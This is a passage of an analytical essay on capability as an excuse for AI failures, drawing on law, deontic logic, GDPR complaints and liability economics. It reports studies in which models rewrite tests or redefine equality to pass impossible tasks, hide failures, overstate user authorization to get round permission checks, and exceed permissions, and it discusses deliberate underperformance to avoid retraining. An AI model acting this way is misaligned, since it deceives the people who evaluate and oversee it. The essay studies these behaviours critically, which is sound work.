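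This is good evidence that the Model Spec had weak spots, but weaker evidence that compliance was impossible. Five models from one company may share the same faults. The three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some violations may have been matters of interpretation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they drew their list of values from conversations with Claude, relied mainly on Claude models to score the answers, and cannot rule out causes other than the specification. A more direct test would be to ask a careful person to write a compliant answer, since success would show that compliance was possible.

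If two rules in a specification truly contradict each other, the system has the strongest possible excuse for breaking one, because greater ability would not have let it follow both. The contradiction does not excuse the developer, which wrote both rules and can change either.

### The muleteer and the sunken barge

The Roman jurist Gaius held a muleteer liable when he was too weak to hold his mules and they trampled another man's slave. Gaius thought it fair to count weakness as a fault, because nobody should take on work when they know, or ought to know, that their weakness will endanger others. The muleteer could do nothing once the mules bolted, but he could have refused the job. Applied to AI developers, "ought to know" covers a company that never tested its assistant on worn labels as well as one that tested it and hid the results.

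English contract law is stricter in one respect, because the earlier choice need not have been careless. In The Super Servant Two (1990), the Dutch company Wijsmuller had agreed to carry a drilling rig from Japan to Europe on one of two giant barges, Super Servant One or Super Servant Two. It planned to use the second barge and committed the first to other customers. The second barge then sank. The Court of Appeal held that the sinking did not automatically end the contract, because Wijsmuller could still have used the first barge and had chosen to send it elsewhere. Lawyers call this self-induced frustration. (A clause in the contract could still protect Wijsmuller if the barge had sunk without its negligence.)

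The decision is harsh on a company that has lost half its capacity and cannot serve everyone. American sales law is more lenient and allows a seller in that position to divide what is left fairly among its customers. But the English rule suits a developer that had a better option and used it elsewhere. For instance, Anthropic chose to release the version of Claude Mythos 5 that had not been given early exercises in accepting that a task is impossible. It could hardly claim that it had no control over a weakness those exercises would have corrected.

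### How far back to trace the fault

Philosophers call the general idea "tracing". A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. His responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice, much as Adams is to blame for missing Brown because he went to the cinema.

Manuel Vargas objected in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that there is often no earlier choice to which we can trace someone's responsibility. He imagined a manager called Jeff who lays off his staff with gross insensitivity and doesn't notice that he is being cruel. Jeff became a jerk on purpose at fifteen, because jerks seemed to be popular. Most people would blame him for how he treats his staff, but a fifteen-year-old could not reasonably have foreseen these layoffs. Vargas concluded that either we are responsible for less than we think or tracing doesn't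 explain why we are responsible.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that the teenage Jeff did not need to foresee the details. He could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, as it did. Their reply works for Jeff, but it depends on how broadly we describe what someone should have foreseen. A developer that trains an assistant only on clean scans may not foresee a missing decimal point on one brand of label, but it can foresee misread numbers. It might reasonably fail to foresee that training the assistant to be more concise would make it drop its warnings about doubtful readings. If nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of failure, we cannot use tracing to blame anyone.

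Tracing an inability back to an earlier fault also shifts responsibility from the system to people. Unlike Jeff, who chose to become a jerk, the pharmacy assistant did not choose its training data. A system's own earlier conduct matters mainly within a single task, when one of its steps makes a later step impossible.

| Stage | The muleteer: taking on work despite a known weakness | The Super Servant Two: using up the means to comply | Tracing: an earlier choice with foreseeable results |
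|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains a label reader that it knows is too small to see fine print | The developer has worn labels to train on but spends the computing time on another product | The developer trains only on clean scans |
| Release | The developer sells the assistant without testing it on worn labels | The developer has two versions and sells the one that reads less well | The developer promises accuracy, and the chain stops having a pharmacist check |
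| Accepting a task | The assistant takes a scan that it has already rated as unreadable | The assistant spends its limited number of image searches on one label and has none left for the next | An agent deletes the old patient records before checking that it can write the new ones |

### What a system still owes

Someone who cannot keep a promise usually has other duties left. Under section 2-615 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a seller of goods who can deliver only part of an order because of an unforeseen event must notify the buyers. An assistant that cannot read a dose can likewise say so instead of stating one, and still do the other parts of the job, such as checking the patient's name. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec required something similar. But doing only part of a job is not always safe. An agent that can transfer only half of a patient's allergy records should probably transfer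 none until someone has decided what to do about the rest.

Logicians call a duty that arises only when someone has violated another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. These obligations cause trouble for standard deontic logic, the simplest formal logic of duties. Suppose four statements about the pharmacy assistant are true:

1. It ought to state the right dose.
2. It ought to be that, if it states the right dose, it sends no correction.
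3. If it states a wrong dose, it ought to send a correction.
4. It states a wrong dose.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that the assistant ought to send no correction, and the last two imply that it ought to send one. The logic does not allow both duties, so these sensible instructions count as inconsistent. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, recommends a logic that separates ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally, there would be no correction to send, but now that the dose is wrong, the actual duty is to correct it. This distinction also answers the argument that a system has nothing left to comply with once it has failed.

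Lawniczak finds a contrary-to-duty obligation in article 20 of the EU's AI Act. Providers of high-risk AI systems must ensure that their systems meet the Act's requirements. A provider that has reason to think a system on the market does not meet them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The article makes no exception for systems that are incapable of meeting the requirements, and a provider that cannot repair a system can still disable it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

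### What models do with impossible tasks

Researchers can test whether models meet these remaining duties by giving them tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests in two sets of programming problems so that a program could pass only by violating the written task. In one problem, the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. A model could therefore follow its instructions by stopping and explaining, even though it could not pass the tests honestly.

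OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the more realistic problems when one test had a wrong value, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On a set of shorter problems with one wrong value, it cheated on 2.9%. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote programs that detected a test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time under the strict one. In the realistic set, Zhong and colleagues also let models end the task by flagging it for a human. This reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and that of another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The task's impossibility therefore does not excuse the OpenAI models' cheating, since both could usually stop when given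 an easy way to do so.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) covers a wider range of work, with 200 tasks in which agents face obstacles such as broken tools or mismatched information sources. It describes agents that hide their failure from the user and do something nobody asked for instead. A pharmacy assistant with a broken scanner would be doing this if it copied a dose from an old order and presented it as a new reading.

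Developers run similar tests on their own models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported removing all the images from a set of questions about charts. Its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Anthropic tests whether a model invents tools or documents it doesn't have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 84.8% when it lacked a capability it needed and 93.8% when it lacked material, while the best earlier models scored 61.8% and 80.8%. Earlier models had often made up results as if they had searched a database. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it also found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission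 checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect the public version, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The improvement is still large, so the impossibility of a task is a poor excuse for a current model that exceeds its permissions.

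### The wrong birthday and the invented murders

Two complaints against OpenAI raise most of these issues. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have false data corrected. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying correction was not possible. It said it could block certain prompts, but could not block the birthday without blocking everything else about him.

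The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far more harmful error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that the current one was more accurate because it could search the web. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped calling him a murderer, but objects that the false data may remain inside the model.

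OpenAI's plea about the birthday is fairly strong if the duty is to correct the model itself. In 2024, probably nobody could reliably change a single fact in a large language model without side effects, so the task was closer to being impossible for anyone than to being impossible only for OpenAI. The plea is much weaker if the duty is to stop giving out the false date, because ChatGPT could have said that it did not know. Web search ended the murder story, which also suggests that a company can sometimes stop a false statement without being able to remove its source.

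noyb's main argument resembles Gaius's. It holds that a system which cannot produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals at all, so OpenAI's inability is a reason to stop and no defense for carrying on. OpenAI knew that its models invent facts, and it offered them to the public anyway. But any chatbot may occasionally say something false about a real person, so a very strict version of this argument would rule out all of them. The wording of the GDPR leaves some room for a middle course. Article 5(1)(d) says that personal data must be accurate, which sounds like a duty of result, but then requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, which sounds like a duty of effort.

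OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that such measures help people avoid misreading the output but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy, according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* adds that OpenAI suggests requesting erasure when correction is not technically feasible. Erasure is then a contrary-to-duty obligation, a fallback for when the original duty is not met, but it would have been little use to Schrems, because OpenAI had also refused his request for erasure.

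Neither complaint has led to a decision. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement and then found that it could not decide the case alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to its complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed it as pending two years and five months after filing. The Irish authority is also leading the Norwegian complaint, which noyb showed as pending after one year and eight months.

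An Italian case that might have provided some guidance did not address this point. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The violations listed in the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) concerned matters such as age checks and the legal basis for training, not the duty of accuracy. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court annulled the fine almost entirely on a procedural ground. The authority's decision had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

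OpenAI may not need to plead inability. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen asked whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data, and suggested that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the murder story as fact and attached it to a man's real name and family, so the story would be hard to class as fiction. If the Irish authority still decided that it was not personal data, the duty of accuracy would not apply.

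## How the excuse affects investment in competence

A developer has less reason to prevent its system's failures if courts, regulators or customers excuse the developer because the system could not have done better. Excusing only the system does not have this effect. For example, an engineer can record that an AI pharmacy assistant was unable to read a label, but if the developer must still pay for the wrong dose, it still has a reason to improve the assistant.

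### The developer's sums

Economists who study accident law compare the cost of preventing accidents with the harm that accidents do. Extending their model to the capability excuse takes four quantities:

- x is what the developer spends on competence, for example on training the assistant with worn labels.
- p(x) is the chance of a failure, which falls as spending rises.
- H is the harm that a failure does.
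- e(x) is the share of failures that others excuse. It falls as competence rises, because an able system could have avoided more of the failures it still has.

Society bears the spending and all of the expected harm:

society's cost = x + p(x)H

The developer bears the spending, but only the harm from failures that nobody excuses:

developer's cost = x + (1 − e(x))p(x)H

Suppose a failure causes $1 million of harm. Without investment, the chance of a failure is 10%, and others excuse every failure because the assistant cannot read worn labels at all. Spending $30,000 cuts the chance to 4%, but others then excuse only half the failures.

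| | No investment | Investment of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Society's cost | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Developer's cost without the excuse | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Developer's cost with the excuse | 0 | 50,000 |

Without the excuse, investing saves the developer 30,000, the same amount it saves society, so the developer invests. With the excuse, doing nothing costs the developer nothing, while investing costs it 50,000. That includes 30,000 for the training and 20,000 for failures it could have blamed on inability if its assistant had stayed less capable. The developer would turn down even free training, because it would still have to pay the 20,000.

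The excuse therefore does two kinds of damage. It weakens the reward for competence, because a developer saves nothing by preventing a failure it would not have paid for. It also taxes competence, because a more able system has fewer excuses. If p′ and e′ are the rates at which p and e change with spending (both negative), an extra dollar of spending saves society −p′H but saves the developer only

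(1 − e)(−p′H) − (−e′)pH

The first term is society's saving, reduced by the share of failures that others excuse. The second is the tax.

The tax can change the decision even when the excuse covers fewer than half of all failures.

| Share of failures excused | Developer's cost if it does nothing | Developer's cost if it invests | Does it invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, whatever the system's ability | 60,000 | 54,000 | Yes |
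| 40%, falling to 10% after the investment | 60,000 | 66,000 | No |

Some investments avoid this problem. Teaching the assistant to use its enlarging tool prevents failures that it could already have avoided and that nobody would have excused, so the developer gets the full benefit. Excusing inability therefore encourages developers to shift spending from new skills to better use of existing ones.

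### Excusing care instead of inability

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) shows that some excuses leave the incentive to take care intact. In his example, an accident causes harm of 100 and has a 15% probability if no care is taken. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected harm is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best, even though it leaves some risk of an accident.

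Under strict liability, injurers pay for all the harm they cause and choose moderate care because it minimizes their total cost. Under a negligence rule that requires moderate care, injurers who take that care pay nothing for accidents that still happen. Taking no care costs them 15, moderate care 3 and high care 6, so they again choose moderate care.

A developer qualifies for the negligence excuse by spending enough on safety, but it can keep the capability excuse by spending too little. In the model, e rises with spending under a negligence rule and falls with spending under the capability excuse. A rule can therefore forgive some failures without discouraging investment if it depends on what the developer did rather than on what its system could do.

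Such a rule requires a court to tell how much spending was enough, which is especially hard for research. As Shavell points out, the court would have to judge how promising a line of research looked at the time. A firm might even avoid starting research, because the early work could prove that the firm could have made its product safer. Uncertainty can also make people too cautious. In another of Shavell's examples, courts sometimes misjudge how careful someone was, so people protect themselves by taking more care than the law requires.

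### One standard for developers of different ability

Whether the required level of care should vary with ability is an older question in this literature. The case for varying it is that care is more burdensome for some people than for others. Ganuza and Gomez (2002) write in *Caution, Children Crossing* that, other things being equal, the more burdensome care is for someone, the less of it they should take.

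William Landes and Richard Posner defended a single standard in 1987. According to Miceli's *On Negligence Rules and Self-Selection* (2006), they argued that finding out each person's costs would cost more than tailored standards could save, except where a difference is obvious, as with blindness. Like Holmes's point about measuring ability, this argument is weaker for AI, although the developer controls most of the evidence.

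A single standard distorts some choices. Miceli explains that people who should take more care than the standard requires will take only the required amount, while those who should take slightly less will take too much. People for whom the standard is far too expensive will violate it and pay for the harm. Shavell adds that they will still take whatever care is worthwhile for them, since it reduces what they pay. A fixed standard therefore need not force a weak developer to spend money trying to meet it, but the developer must pay for the harm that results from its weakness.

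Miceli instead proposes basing the standard on those for whom taking care is least burdensome, and increasing liability gradually the further someone falls short. In principle, everyone would then choose a level of care that suits how burdensome it is for them. He concedes that designing the ideal version would take at least as much information as setting individual standards.

Warren Schwartz, a law professor, pointed out in 1989 that legal standards affect who takes part in an activity. If courts judged very bad drivers by their own ability, those drivers could meet the standard without paying for any of the damage they caused, so they would have no reason to stay off the road. Under a fixed standard they have to pay, which gives them a reason to drive only when the trip is worth the risk. A fixed standard would similarly discourage a developer from selling a label reader that it cannot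 make good enough to meet the standard.

*The reasonable person standard* (Endres and Friehe, 2014) is the closest match to the investment model. In its model, people can invest in making precautions cheaper, and a uniform standard may encourage this more than a standard tailored to each person's costs. A tailored standard suits people's present abilities but requires more of anyone who improves.

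Ability can make a precaution cheaper or less necessary. Korsmo (2013), in *Lost in Translation*, objects that scholars have concentrated almost entirely on one of these effects, though the two call for very different standards. Suppose a rule requires every pharmacy assistant to scan each label twice. If better software makes scanning cheaper, the developer keeps the saving and has a reason to invest. If better software makes the second scan pointless, the developer gains nothing from that improvement because the rule still requires the scan. A tailored rule that waived the second scan would encourage more investment. Charging developers for harm instead of skipped steps avoids this problem because they then benefit from anything that reduces harm.

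According to *Reasonableness*, the law seldom raises its standard for people who find compliance easy, which preserves the incentive to become more able. If an assistant that can detect forged labels must report them, its developer has one more way to be at fault, which slightly discourages building that ability. The requirement is still justified when using the ability is almost no burden, as with reporting a forgery.

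### Developers that cannot pay

Removing the excuse has little effect on a developer that could not pay for the harm anyway. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. People who cannot pay for all the harm they might do treat any loss greater than their assets as if it only equaled their assets.

Suppose the pharmacy developer could pay at most 200,000 of the 1,000,000. If it does nothing, it expects to pay 20,000. If it invests, it spends 30,000 and still expects to pay 8,000, for a total of 38,000. It will not invest, even without an excuse. With these numbers, the investment pays off only for a developer that has more than 500,000 to lose. A large company can have the same problem if its system could cause a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

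Shavell discusses several remedies. The law could also hold liable someone with more money and some control over the risk, such as a parent company. It could require a minimum level of assets to enter the activity, but this might exclude a small firm whose product is useful and nearly harmless. Regulators could require particular precautions, if they know enough to choose the right ones. Criminal penalties could deter people who have little money to lose.

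### Limits that money cannot remove

Developers can object that some limits will remain however much they spend. If another 30,000 would cut the chance of failure only from 10% to 9.5%, a developer without an excuse would expect to pay 125,000 if it invested and 100,000 if it did not, so it would be right not to invest. In such a case, the excuse does not affect how competent the system is, because the developer would skip the training either way and the training was not worthwhile.

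Refusing the excuse can still affect how widely people use the system. Shavell gives the example of a product that costs 12 to make with proper care and still causes expected harm of 3 to strangers. Competition sets the price at 15 if the maker pays for that harm and at 12 if it doesn't. At 12, someone who values the product at 13 will buy it, although its full cost is 15. Similarly, a label-reading system whose limits are permanent may be worth using in a warehouse, where a mistake delays a parcel, but not at a pharmacy counter. Making its developer pay for failures discourages its use at the pharmacy.

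The objection is therefore strongest when current methods cannot remove the limit, abstaining would not have prevented the harm, and the remaining risk is small. Even then, later research may remove the limit, and a developer that pays for failures has more reason to fund that research.

### Useful systems that strict rules drive out

A developer that pays for all the harm its system causes may withdraw the system even if it does more good than harm, because developers rarely collect all the benefits. Suppose the pharmacy assistant is worth 150,000 in total, but the developer can charge only 60,000 for it. If limited capability is no excuse, the developer's best option is to invest in competence, which brings its total cost to 70,000. It would lose money at that price, so it would stop selling the assistant.

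| Rule | What the developer does | Benefits minus society's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse for inability | Sells without investing | 50,000 |
| No excuse | Stops selling | 0 |
| Excuse only for a developer that invests the 30,000 | Invests and sells | 80,000 |

With these numbers, excusing inability is better than allowing no excuse, which is a serious objection to treating strictness as the safe choice. But an excuse that depends on proper investment in competence is better than both. The case for leniency is also stronger for a new kind of system, because everyone can learn about its risks from early use, including competitors that contributed nothing to it.

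The objection fails when a developer can raise its price to cover the harm, or when the harm exceeds the benefits. If the assistant were worth only 65,000 to everyone together, driving it out would be the right result, because its total cost would be at least 70,000.

### What customers already reward

Developers have commercial reasons to build competent systems even if the law excuses every failure. Shavell shows that a fully informed market can make liability unnecessary when customers bear the risk. Suppose a product costs 10 to make without care and exposes its buyer to an expected loss of 9. Care adds 2 to the price and reduces the expected loss to 3. Buyers who know this will choose the careful product, because its total cost to them is 15 rather than 19. If they cannot tell the two products apart, no firm will spend the extra 2.

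Shavell observes that repeat commercial buyers often know more about risks than ordinary consumers do. A pharmacy chain that buys thousands of readings a day could compare assistants on its own labels. But the patient suffers the harm and has no say in which assistant the chain buys. The chain has good reason to pay for accuracy if it loses money or customers over wrong doses, and much less reason if it can avoid those losses by pointing to the assistant's limits.

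Market pressure probably does more than liability to make systems better at tasks that customers can easily judge, such as writing a working program. An excuse is more likely to lead developers to neglect skills that customers seldom see until something goes wrong.

### Stopping a system before release

A developer that applies a release standard deals with poor performance before anyone has to decide whether to excuse it. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied one in September 2026, when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

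*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

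Both faults look more like tendencies than missing skills, but OpenAI did not have to determine which they were before deciding not to release the model. A developer whose model falls short of the required standard loses sales whatever the reason, so it has a motive to fix missing skills as well as bad tendencies.

A binding release standard can also influence a developer that could never pay for the harm. Suppose a regulator bans pharmacy assistants that fail more than 5% of the time. The developer that could pay at most 200,000 must now invest to earn its 60,000. Its costs rise to 38,000, leaving a profit of 22,000.

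Release standards also have weaknesses. Tests can miss failures that appear only in use, and standards that are too strict keep useful systems from being released, as strict liability can. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, a large improvement would make the next model harder to release, which would also penalize competence. OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, and a company short of money might be more lenient. Zeff describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, so it is little evidence of what other companies would do.

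A pass mark also gives developers no reason to exceed it. Once the pharmacy assistant passes with a failure rate of 4%, its developer could perhaps spend another 4,000 to reduce the rate to 3%, which would prevent 10,000 of expected harm. The developer will do so only if customers would reward the improvement or if it must still pay for a good part of the harm its assistant does after release.

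## How the excuse affects honesty about limits

A developer usually knows more than its customers about what its system does badly. Suppose the pharmacy developer's tests show that its assistant often misreads worn labels. If the developer tells the pharmacy chain, staff can type in those labels by hand, but the chain may also buy less of the product. The rule for excusing failures affects whether the developer runs the tests at all and whether it tells the chain the results.

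### What silence costs

Suppose the assistant's errors cause expected harm of 100,000 a year, including 80,000 from errors on worn labels. Disclosing this weakness prevents the 80,000 in harm but costs the developer 20,000 in lost sales. Suppose also that testing is free. The developer's total cost then depends on the rule.

| Rule | Tests and discloses | Tests and stays silent | Does not test |
|---|---|---|---|
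| Inability always excuses | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Inability excuses only if the developer disclosed the limit beforehand | 40,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The developer is liable only for limits it knew about | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0 |

If inability always excuses a violation, the developer never pays for harm, so disclosing limits only loses it sales. If inability excuses only the errors a developer warned about, an honest developer loses 20,000 in sales and pays 20,000 for errors it had not warned about. Its total loss of 40,000 is far less than the 100,000 it would pay if it stayed silent. If a developer is liable only for limits it knows about, one that has found a weakness is better off disclosing it, but it would have been better off still if it had never looked for weaknesses.

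With these numbers, a developer would face the same costs with no excuse as with one that depends on disclosure. The two rules differ only when customers ignore the warning. If some branches kept scanning worn labels and 40,000 of the harm continued, the developer would pay 80,000 in all with no excuse, but still 40,000 with the conditional excuse. The lower amount seems fair to a developer that warned its customers clearly.

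An excuse that depends on disclosure also tempts the developer to bury the warning, since a warning that nobody reads loses no sales. If the developer put it on page 40 of its terms of service and the excuse still applied, it would pay only 20,000, while patients would suffer the full 100,000 of harm. The excuse therefore works only if someone checks that the disclosure reached the people who could act on it.

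### When customers assume the worst

Markets can sometimes force disclosure without any legal rule. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained how in separate papers in 1981, and others later called the process unraveling. Suppose three assistants misread 1, 5 and 9 labels in every 1,000. If no developer publishes its figure, a chain will expect each assistant to misread the average, 5. The developer of the best assistant therefore gains by publishing. The chain will then expect the other two to average 7, so the developer with 5 publishes too. The chain can then infer that the remaining assistant misreads 9, even if its developer stays silent.

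This argument holds only if customers can verify the figures, know that the developer has them, and draw the right conclusion from silence. The 20,000 in sales would be lost only if at least one of these conditions failed, since a chain that already expected the worst would not buy less after hearing it. The most likely failure is that the chain does not know whether the developer has tested worn labels, so a developer with bad results can pass for one with no results. Excusing unknown limits makes this easier, because more developers will choose not to test.

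Making disclosure compulsory does not fully solve the problem. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, accept that compulsory disclosure is better for consumers given what firms already know. But firms allowed to keep bad news to themselves will look for more information about risks, so voluntary disclosure could be better for society overall. They reach the same results when firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, firms in their model do not care whether they reveal a risk, and the two rules are equivalent. This may be because customers who expect full compensation have little reason to avoid a risky product.

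If the pharmacy developer had to pay for every wrong dose, disclosure would save it 60,000, because the chain could use the information to prevent harm. A court could also treat a developer as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have shown, much as Gaius's muleteer was liable for a weakness he should have known about. Under the rule that covers only known limits, this change would raise the cost of not testing from 0 to 80,000. But it would be hard to decide which tests were reasonable, because an AI system has too many possible weaknesses for anyone to look for them all.

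### Reasons to look less able

A developer can also mislead people by understating what its system can do. Economists who studied Soviet factories described a "ratchet effect", in which planners based next year's target on this year's output. A manager who beat the target by a wide margin could expect a harder one, so many managers held production down.

Suppose the chain requires the assistant to read 90% of worn labels correctly and pays the developer a bonus of 5,000 if it reaches 98%. If it does, the chain raises the contract's target to 98% for the next three years, which costs the developer 3,000 a year to meet. Showing the better result earns the developer 5,000 but costs 9,000, so the developer is better off reporting 90%. The chain could avoid this by fixing the targets for all the years in advance.

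Any standard that rises with demonstrated ability gives developers a reason to understate what their systems can do. In the investment model, a developer lost excuses when it made its system more capable, but here it can keep them by hiding the improvement. Competition limits this effect, because a developer can't advertise a useful skill it is hiding. The incentive to understate is stronger for abilities that don't attract customers, such as one that would require the developer to add an expensive safeguard.

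Training might give a model a similar tendency, even though the model may not remember past targets or plan for future ones as a factory manager does. If a model happened to score better in training when it appeared weak, training would reinforce whatever made it appear weak. A model that can work out what a test is for might also perform badly on purpose because it expects a good result to lead to retraining or tighter restrictions. Deliberate underperformance makes the capability excuse unreliable, because a model that is holding back can produce the same poor results as one that lacks the ability. Developers therefore have good reason to try to elicit a better performance before relaxing a requirement because a model did badly.

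### Scoring guesses and admissions

The most common dishonesty about limits is probably a less calculated kind, in which a model that does not know an answer gives one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring rewards guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Giving the model a search engine does not change this, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

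"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a scale of 1 to 10, but its rubric suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

Their solution is to tell the model in advance how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

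*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, which does not match its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
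|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −1.0 | Abstain |
| 70% | 0.7 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | Answer |

The capability excuse can remove this penalty. If a grader forgives wrong answers because the model could not have known the right ones, guessing on those questions again scores better on average than saying "I don't know." The grader can still allow for the model's inability to answer by giving "I don't know" 0 points and deducting points for wrong answers.

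The penalty also discourages false claims of ignorance. A model with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 points lower on average if it says it doesn't know. The reward for admitting ignorance has to stay below what a competent answer would earn, or the model will learn to claim inability on questions it can answer.

Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to match each penalty to the harm an error would do, because the harm varies with the question and the user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary confidence threshold as long as the instructions state it. But the developer of a pharmacy assistant knows what the product is for and could choose a threshold to suit. If the assistant should give a dose only when it is at least 99.9% certain, the penalty for a wrong dose would be 999 points.

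A threshold is useful only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) try to train this skill directly. Their models state a numerical confidence with each answer. The training reward gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

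Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question, and its penalty is the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it always claims 100% confidence, its average penalty is 0.4. If it claims 60%, the average is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the lowest possible, so the model minimizes its penalty by being honest about its reliability. Damani and colleagues report that training with this penalty improved both accuracy and confidence estimates, whereas training on correctness alone often makes confidence estimates worse.

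### Whether models know when to stop

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It made the puzzles harder by raising the count of numbers from three to eight. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It produced an expression that equaled 0.6 but said that it equaled 0.3.

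With ordinary instructions, the five models in the main comparison almost never gave up, however often they failed. When encouraged to admit defeat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model did so noticeably more often, which suggests that they had some ability to recognize a hopeless puzzle and had not been using it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still never gave up.

The team then examined Qwen3-32B, counting a puzzle as within its ability if it succeeded in more than half of its attempts. In 20% of cases the model answered a puzzle that was beyond it, and in 3.4% it refused one it could usually solve. It judged its limits worst on the hardest puzzles, where it declined only about 30% of those it could not solve and refused about 10% of those it could.

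Between 57% and 68% of the failed attempts, depending on difficulty, looked like sound reasoning but contained a slip such as bad arithmetic or using a number twice. Overconfident attempts were also two or three times as long as a proper refusal.

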